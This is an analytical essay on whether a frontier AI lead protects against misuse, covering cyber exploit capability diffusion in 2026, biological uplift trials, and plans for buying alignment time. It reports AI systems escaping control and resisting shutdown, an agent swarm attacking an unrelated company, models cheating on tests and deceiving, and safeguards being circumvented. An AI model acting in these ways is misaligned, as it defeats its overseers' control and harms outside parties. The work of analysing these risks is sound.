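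| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

Increasing the number of independent attackers from one to a hundred raises the 61 per cent in the second row of the table to almost 100, but hardly changes the 9 per cent in the fifth row. A defender that finds nearly everything leaves little for attackers to find, however many there are. A world in which both sides have modest AI may therefore be more dangerous than one in which both have very strong AI, but the transition from the first to the second is difficult.

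The later, defensive phase depends on the supply of flaws running out. If programmers keep adding code with new flaws, the defender has to start again each time. Other kinds of attack may have no such phase.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom describes an attack that has no defence. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. His main example is "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need material that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, and others would follow. A government with ten thousand bombs could not shield its cities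 from one person with one bomb, so *g* is unlimited.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make it extremely likely that civilisation will be devastated, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no institution can solve the most serious global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He considers four remedies: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of people's motives, much stronger preventive policing, and effective global governance. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, policing would have to catch almost every attempt, which could mean watching everyone all the time, and he acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant.

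The thought experiment shows that such a technology is conceivable, but not that AI will produce one. Even if one existed, stronger AI could help the police find someone preparing an attack. The defender's lead would then work by preventing attacks, since nothing could cancel their effects.

### Software vulnerabilities

Software is the most favourable case for the defender because a repair can remove a weakness completely and costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a widely used program has 20 flaws. The leader's systems take a week on average to find any given flaw, and 100 attackers each search at a thousandth of that speed. The leader is then ten times as likely as all the attackers together to find a given flaw first, but the chance that it finds all 20 first is only about 15 per cent.

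If the leader instead starts four weeks before any attacker has a capable model, it will probably have found all the flaws, or all but one, by the time attackers start. The chance that attackers find at least one flaw before the leader does falls from 85 to about 3 per cent. The example assumes instant repairs and no new flaws, but it shows that superior models help a defender much more if it can use them before attackers have theirs.

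The diffusion margin therefore matters most, and the leader should compare it with the time needed to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed. The capability gap shortens the first two steps. The runner-up margin sets the limit only if the runner-up attacks or publishes its model. Premise 4 is weak for maintained software but remains strong for old industrial equipment that nobody updates, where an attacker at level *T* can get in however far ahead the leader is.

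### Engineered pathogens

A vaccine is harder to deploy than a software fix. Doctors have to notice an outbreak, factories have to make the vaccine, and health services have to distribute it. A better model speeds up the design but not necessarily these other steps. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor could easily find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers biological weapons the greatest concern, partly because they are so hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

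Few useful defences depend on having a better model than the attacker. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes four layers: controlling access to dangerous information, screening orders for DNA and RNA, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack quickly enough, and tracing it well enough, to deter the next one. She thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but not a state with a weapons programme. Governments and companies need time and money to build these layers. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

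For pathogens, then, the absolute level matters most, and the relevant margin is the usable time before the first group with the intent and the laboratory also gets a good enough model. That time depends on where *T* lies, and evidence from computer-based tests conflicts with laboratory evidence on this point.

Tests suggest that models already help novices a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on problems from eight test sets. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the test sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI,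 so differences in time may explain part of this. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions. Experts scored 22 per cent on average, novices using models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. The test does not measure the ability to carry out an experiment.

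*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which tested practical work. The non-profit Active Site ran the randomised experiment over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 novices had a fully equipped laboratory and received only safety instruction and a four-hour course on using language models. One group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The other group had only the internet. The main measure was success in three tasks that model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus widely used in gene therapy.

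Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. With models, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

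Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* takes this result as some assurance that the effect was not large, but it is weak assurance about moderate effects. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, buy materials or join the tasks into one project, but harder in that they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help.

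If novices fail for lack of "tacit knowledge", skill acquired only through practice, better text from a better model may not help them much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the cause of the failures in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments from 17, which they could do on a computer. Order records suggested that 56 of the 60 who ordered any materials had chosen correctly. But many had ordered several fragments, and 27 of the 60 used the wrong ones in their final attempt. Four more used the wrong method of assembly. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

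Their success rate at the hands-on part was therefore up to 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent that the original count implied. The 29 may have been more able than the others, so the rate for a typical novice could be lower. Still, much of the failure came from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, which also developed the virology test.

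The Stanford biologist Drew Endy considers the effect of current chatbots on biological risk relatively limited and worries more about models trained directly on genomes, according to a *New York Times* analysis reported by enikos.gr. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim observes that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and that those who do rarely have the expertise. Amodei, quoted in the same article, fears that AI will supply the expertise to a potentially large number of malicious but otherwise average people.

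On balance, the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. If bad advice was a large part of what held novices back, ordinary progress is removing that barrier, and open-weight models will follow. RAND's team found the open-weight models it tested quite comparable to frontier models in virology, and could remove their safeguards cheaply. Having the best model does not by itself protect anyone, though a leader can use it to help build the other layers of defence.

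### An AI that escapes a follower's control

Suppose a less careful developer builds an AI system that copies itself onto other computers and resists being shut down. If Yudkowsky is right that a system above some capability level can destroy the world no matter who else has one, only the system's absolute capability matters. Christiano assumes instead that trustworthy AI would hold nearly all the resources, which would make this system a small competitor.

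A small competitor needs time to become a large one. If it starts with 0.1 per cent of the world's AI compute and doubles its resources every year relative to everyone else's, it takes ten years to reach half. Even if its relative resources grow tenfold each year, it takes three years. Stronger systems could use that time to trace its copies, repair the flaws it exploits and close the accounts through which it rents computers.

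But the escaped system doesn't need half of the world's compute if it can use a weapon that is very hard to defend against. With a pathogen, 0.1 per cent might be enough. A leader is therefore no better protected against an escaped AI than against the most destructive weapon the AI can obtain. Good biological defences would also help protect against loss of control.

Where the contest is over computers and money, the most dangerous careless developer is the one closest behind the leader. If the frontier advances by 14 points a year, a system that escapes from a runner-up two months behind is only about 2 points weaker than the leader's best, while one from a developer a year behind is 14 points weaker. With a *g* of 5 points, the defence holds against the weaker system but fails against the runner-up's. In this case the runner-up margin matters more than the diffusion margin, which is the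 reverse of what the diffusion argument implies.

The leader can offset many weaker attackers only if it has stronger systems that it can trust. If it stops at the dangerous level of capability because it can't control anything more capable, followers will catch up. If it continues without solving the control problem, its own systems may be the first to escape.

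## Using the lead to prepare defences: cyber capability in 2026

A leader can use its head start to fix the weaknesses that a dangerous capability would exploit, since the repairs keep working after attackers catch up. Anthropic and a group of software companies tried this on a large scale in 2026. In April Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to a model that could write working attacks. By the end of August anyone could download a model that came close to it on some tests.

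### Buffers and adaptation

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Better forecasting starts the buffer earlier, and limited restrictions on access delay its end. She therefore approves of the current practice of keeping frontier models private and publishing comparable ones months or years later, but she opposes trying to restrict access permanently.

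For cybersecurity, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, and rewarding companies that build the newest models' skills into widely used defensive software before attackers have those skills. She also wants plans for how an economy would recover from a major attack. She thinks frontier models can defend against older ones to some extent in some cases, though some people argue they always can. She treats this defence as one part of a broader effort, much of which needs no AI. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, or that infrastructure operators may find the changes too hard to make in time.

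*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes more systematically what a society could do with such a buffer. It divides the path to a harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Policies aimed at the first two stages change which capabilities exist or who has them. Societal adaptation reduces the harm that follows from a given capability and a given degree of spread.

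Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tries to get into a company's systems by sending deceptive emails written for particular people. "Avoidance" makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by hiding staff contact details or threatening punishment. "Defence" makes the attempt fail, through staff training or by letting very few employees see sensitive files. "Remedy" limits the damage once the criminal is inside, for instance by keeping some false documents on the company's servers so that a buyer of the stolen files cannot rely on them. Their examples of remedy for attacks on critical infrastructure are spare capacity, rapid repair plans and compensation.

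The effects of the three kinds of adaptation multiply. If *n* is the number of attempted attacks, *s* the share that succeed and *d* the average damage from a success, the expected damage is *n* × *s* × *d*. Halving all three cuts the damage to an eighth. But if a cheaper capability then multiplies the number of attempts by ten, the damage is a quarter higher than at the start. Adaptation therefore has to keep improving as a capability spreads, unless it can bring one of the three factors close to zero, as a software repair can for a particular flaw.

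Like Toner, Bernardi and his co-authors expect controls on development and access to become less practical as the number of developers grows. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024, four years after OpenAI trained it. They compare adaptation to building flood defences and controls to cutting carbon emissions, because neither makes the other unnecessary.

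### A restricted release

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or procedure that uses it. Many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, so a model that is good at finding them may still be unable to carry out an attack.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do both. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call its skill at writing exploits a "step-change" over earlier frontier models. They were most worried that it could go all the way from a flaw to a complete exploit, and they say this is one of the main reasons Anthropic released it through an invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing, and not to the public. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the programme began in April 2026 and grew to roughly 200 vetted organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation,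 which could use the model only for defensive research.

Some observers suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of the confusion to the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum, so the tests could not show a large difference between them. Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines several harder tests that came out later, "unambiguously" shows a big jump for Mythos Preview in exploiting flaws.

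Anthropic's lead over the runner-up depends on the measure. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's multi-step attack simulations. The institute dates both models' advances to April, so the lead was very short on that measure, but GPT-5.5 had not caught up on exploit writing.

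Anthropic's original restriction also did not last long. On 9 June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, which SecureWorld describes as the same underlying model with guardrails that pass risky security questions to a safer one. While Fable 5 was on sale, protection against misuse by customers depended on those guardrails. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable both Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

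### The lag in July

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first measurements of how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models in cyber capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and concludes that they perform about as well as the leading closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

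One part of the study tested models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks that a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to tasks that normally need a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

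The other part used simulated company networks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. V4-Pro's lag on this test must therefore be more than seven months, which puts it outside the headline range.

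UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks have no active defenders, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute also can't tell whether a model that stops halfway lacks a security skill or just loses track of a long task. On the other hand, it may slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

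The open models were also much cheaper. A full-length network attack cost about $85 with either of the Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running the models on other hardware might cost more or less.

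The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also placed GLM-5.2's cyber capability level with Opus 4.6, but put its overall capability closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If both comparisons are right, cyber capability spread about two months faster than general capability. But all of these comparisons concern levels that closed models had reached by February. As UK AISI said, they could not show whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

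### What Kimi K3 could not do

At first, Kimi K3 seemed to be evidence that they would not, at least not soon. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in a component of the Chrome browser. Models earn credit for each stage they complete on the way from a known flaw to a working exploit.

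Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives 76.2 per cent for the American frontier. The gap was widest at the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached that stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

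It did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, whereas the best closed models managed six or seven. A 10 per cent success rate gives less protection than it seems if an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent in ten tries and about 90 per cent in 22. In a real network, though, each failure might alert the defenders, and the simulation doesn't include this risk.

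Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached similar conclusions in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 could sustain attacks that GLM-5.2 could not, but it solved none of the challenges in the hardest set.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, may explain the gap. American companies block many requests for exploits, so followers cannot train on those answers. If this explanation is right, restricting access to a model also withholds training material from followers, and so protects everyone for longer than benchmark lags in other subjects imply.

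### GLM-5.3 and the level of April

The next Chinese model weakened that hope within a month. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected launch partners got access first, much as in Glasswing. The governance researcher Gabriel Wagner, quoted by Baptista and Chen, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

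KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, which has the same base model. Z.ai attributes the gain to more reinforcement learning and says it did not train GLM-5.3 specifically for cybersecurity. A follower can therefore acquire much of the missing skill through its own training, without seeing a leader's exploits. Restricting access may have delayed Chinese developers, but not for long.

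Z.ai measured the score of 54.4 itself, but two other results make it more credible. Z.ai's figure for the older GLM-5.2 agrees with the British and American institutes' measurement, and Anthropic found something similar for GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Anthropic has no interest in flattering a competitor, but it sells closed models and so has an interest in making open-weight ones look dangerous. An independent repetition would therefore be valuable.

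Epoch AI's cyber index, however, puts GLM-5.3 behind Mythos Preview. Epoch AI used the model's score on this index to estimate its lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, that lag puts it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, estimated a lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. An earlier study, which rated tasks by how long they take human experts, put the previous model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*.

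| Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag in cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| Study reported by 4o4 AI | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The type of task explains some of the spread. GLM-5.3 is strongest at finding flaws. Z.ai reports that it scored 84.5 per cent on the CyberGym test, slightly above the newer Mythos 5's 83.8 per cent. In a six-hour test of writing exploits, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Long attacks are harder still. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes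 Irregular's trial of 13 realistic multi-stage scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical.

Irregular also found that memorisation may make some tests of flaw-finding unreliable. When it planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs, code that GLM-5.3 had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect the change without identifying why it is dangerous. Closed models also use memorised code, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes the measured lag too short or too long.

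In November two more tests suggested that the gap on common kinds of attack had become small. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had models try to break into two simulated corporate systems. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to use one company's network to reach another's. OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives in that scenario and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

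An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. An attacker could therefore make about 6 to 23 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the better model. Defenders can test their own networks at the same lower price.

The security firm A Security built new web applications for its test, so no model could have memorised them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The five did not include Mythos, and each application had only 14 flaws, so the result is weak evidence about the best closed models.

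### What the months bought

Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had four to five months between the start of Glasswing in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Their results depended heavily on who had to do the repairs.

Mozilla used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security flaws in its Firefox browser. It later found 271 with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed them all in a single release, Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that some of these flaws would have been useful only to an attacker who had already broken through another layer of protection.

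Mozilla drew an optimistic conclusion. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding one flaw that automated tools had missed, while defenders had to find them all. Mozilla says it has found no type of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. If that holds, defenders can cheaply find any flaw that an expert attacker could find at great expense, and they can find it first. This is the favourable case, in which the supply of flaws eventually runs out.

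Most software has no full-time security team like Mozilla's. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that by 22 May, Anthropic had confirmed 1,587 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity and had told maintainers about an estimated 530 of them. The maintainers had patched 75. Several asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't design the fixes fast enough.

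If those 75 patches took seven weeks, maintainers were patching about ten flaws a week. At that pace, they would have patched about 220 of the 530 by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, leaving more than half of the flaws they knew about open. They may have sped up later, since some of the reports must still have been new in May. But to finish in time, they would have had to work more than twice as fast, even if no new reports came in.

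Evidence about the companies in Glasswing is harder to assess. It comes from a social-media post, reproduced by Mediafax, that summarises a paper. The paper compares 13 large American firms, which received Mythos Preview in April, with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get it. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected, or 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. Most of the increase came from their own security teams, whose finds rose from about 4 a month to 32.

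The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Against 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40 per cent, which would be about 12 extra flaws a month on the same base. Chinese firms may differ from American ones in how they find and disclose flaws, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of what access to Mythos added. But it may be too low. According to the post, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws moved from the 13 firms to other companies' software. If some of them moved to the 26, Glasswing indirectly raised disclosures in the comparison group too.

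Anthropic chose the firms, so they may have been improving faster anyway. The paper also counts disclosed flaws, so it can't show how many flaws remain or whether customers installed the fixes, which determine how many attacks succeed.

Nearly all of these results concern what Bernardi and his co-authors call defence. They show little about remedy, such as whether a hospital could keep working after an attack, although remedy is the one kind of adaptation that doesn't require anyone to find the right flaw in time.

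### Fixes that help attackers

Repairing a flaw can also show attackers where it is. Firefox's code is public, so a fix becomes visible when a programmer adds it, but most users receive it only with the next release. In the meantime, anyone who can work out what the fix was for can attack users of the old version. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. Until recently it was not very dangerous, because few people had the skill to turn a fix into an exploit quickly.

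Anthropic tested how much AI changes this. Without human help, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. It built another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some exploits when the company switched off their safeguards.

On 29 October Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had also turned unreleased security fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If someone using one of those releases visited a malicious web page, the attacker could read files from their computer. According to the Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the releases dated from 17 September to 26 October, and the model needed 12 to 48 hours for each.

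If a fix is public for a week before users receive it, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit from it has five days left to use it. Mozilla had long aimed to make exploits so expensive that only actors with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, but an ordinary criminal can afford one at $1,000.

Every attack also relied on the same undisclosed flaw, which GLM-5.3 found anew each time. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. Either months of searching with stronger models had missed at least one serious flaw in a very well-maintained program, or programmers had added it since. In both cases, defenders were not yet finding every flaw first, as Mozilla hopes they will.

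Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying the same method against Chrome and failed. This is evidence that a well-defended program can still resist an open-weight model, though a better model might succeed. Users who don't install updates don't have this protection. Kumari reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in charges.

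Epoch AI recommends that developers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Glasswing may leave organisations that update slowly worse off until they install the fixes, because a sweep that produces hundreds of fixes at once gives attackers hundreds of clues to the flaws.

### How much open weights changed

One way to read these events is that open weights bring forward attacks that would have happened anyway. On this view, if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attacks would have come sooner but would not have been different in kind. Closed models also help attackers who get around their safeguards, and a criminal with a stolen or borrowed account may not need to download any weights. Most organisations were also slow to install fixes long before AI could write exploits.

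Open weights also help defenders. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai, a security company, used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Z.ai itself published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects. Experts Metz quotes expect more attacks soon but think better defences will balance them over time.

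The opposing view is that the buffer was too short for most defenders to use. Maintainers had patched a small fraction of the serious flaws by late May, and four or five months after Glasswing began, anyone could download a model with comparable results on exploit writing. In *A year to fix security*, the programmer jyn thinks frontier models can find and fix the flaws in the time that remains, and that the hard part will be getting people to install the fixes. Z.ai can't withdraw GLM-5.3 from people who misuse it. Anthropic found that its safeguards were easy to get around and that users could weaken its refusals while keeping most of its ability.

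The two views differ on how many attackers lacked only a model that would not refuse to help them. If capable criminals could already get what they needed from closed models, open weights mainly lower their costs. If safeguards and account checks had kept out many less skilled people, publishing the weights adds new attackers. The tests of 2026 can't settle this because they measure what models can do in simulations. A rise in reported flaws or attacks wouldn't settle it either, because defenders and attackers use closed and open models at the same time. Investigators would need to know which model the attackers used in a large sample of real cases, and whether a closed model would have refused.

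The disagreement matters more for deciding how hard to fight for a longer buffer than for deciding how to use one. Leading developers already create a new buffer with each restricted model. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, and its first users included Mozilla and Cisco. The value of an extra month varies greatly between defenders. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one release, so it may gain more from delivering updates faster than from extra time. The volunteers who were fixing about ten serious flaws a week would fix some 45 more in an extra month, but extra programmers could achieve the same without anyone delaying a model.

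## Using the lead to make the leader's own systems safe

Software repairs protect other people's computers from attackers, but they don't make the leader's own AI easier to control. To do that, a leader can slow down near a dangerous capability level and use its head start for alignment research, which aims to make an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Published versions of this plan allow between two months and ten years for the research. The longer the plan takes, the more actors besides the runner-up can undermine it.

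### Versions of the plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the usual method of shaping a model's behaviour by having people rate its answers would fail once systems became smarter than the raters. Developers would need new methods and would have to use AI systems for some of the research. He also expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to give a decisive military advantage, and thought China could compete for it. He argued that a healthy American lead would leave a margin for safety, but that Chinese spies could erase that margin by stealing model parameters and research secrets.

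Aschenbrenner's margin is mainly a lead over one rival state. He expected open models to fade. In the forum thread *How did Leopold do*, a commenter grading his forecasts marked that one wrong because DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models were only about three to six months behind the frontier, though others in the thread disagreed.

In the "slowdown" branch of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an American company finds evidence that its most advanced system is misaligned. The company stops using the system and builds a replacement whose reasoning people can read, even though a Chinese rival is only months behind.

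*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by the political will behind them and the time this provides. Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months and aims for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff of the work from people to AI systems. In Plan D, the company gives minimal support, so a small internal team does what it can with limited compute.

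A company following Plan C has to decide when to pause. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* favours waiting until AI systems are just capable enough for a handoff. A more cautious company would pause earlier, when it might not be able to control anything smarter, but this would use up part of its lead before a handoff was possible. The roadmap accepts some early risk of losing control in exchange for more time to make the handoff safe. If the control methods fail before the pause, the company may not get the chance to prepare a handoff.

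In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a slower pace for the whole industry. He writes that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense to him because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could now learn a great deal from them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment.

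Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, the extra time would go to better day-to-day operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model. Developers could also set checkpoints that require evidence of specific safety properties when a model reaches a given capability, before it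 advances or goes on sale.

### A race between careful and careless teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many precautions a leader can take and still win when others are close behind. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

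A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to compete as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of

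*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

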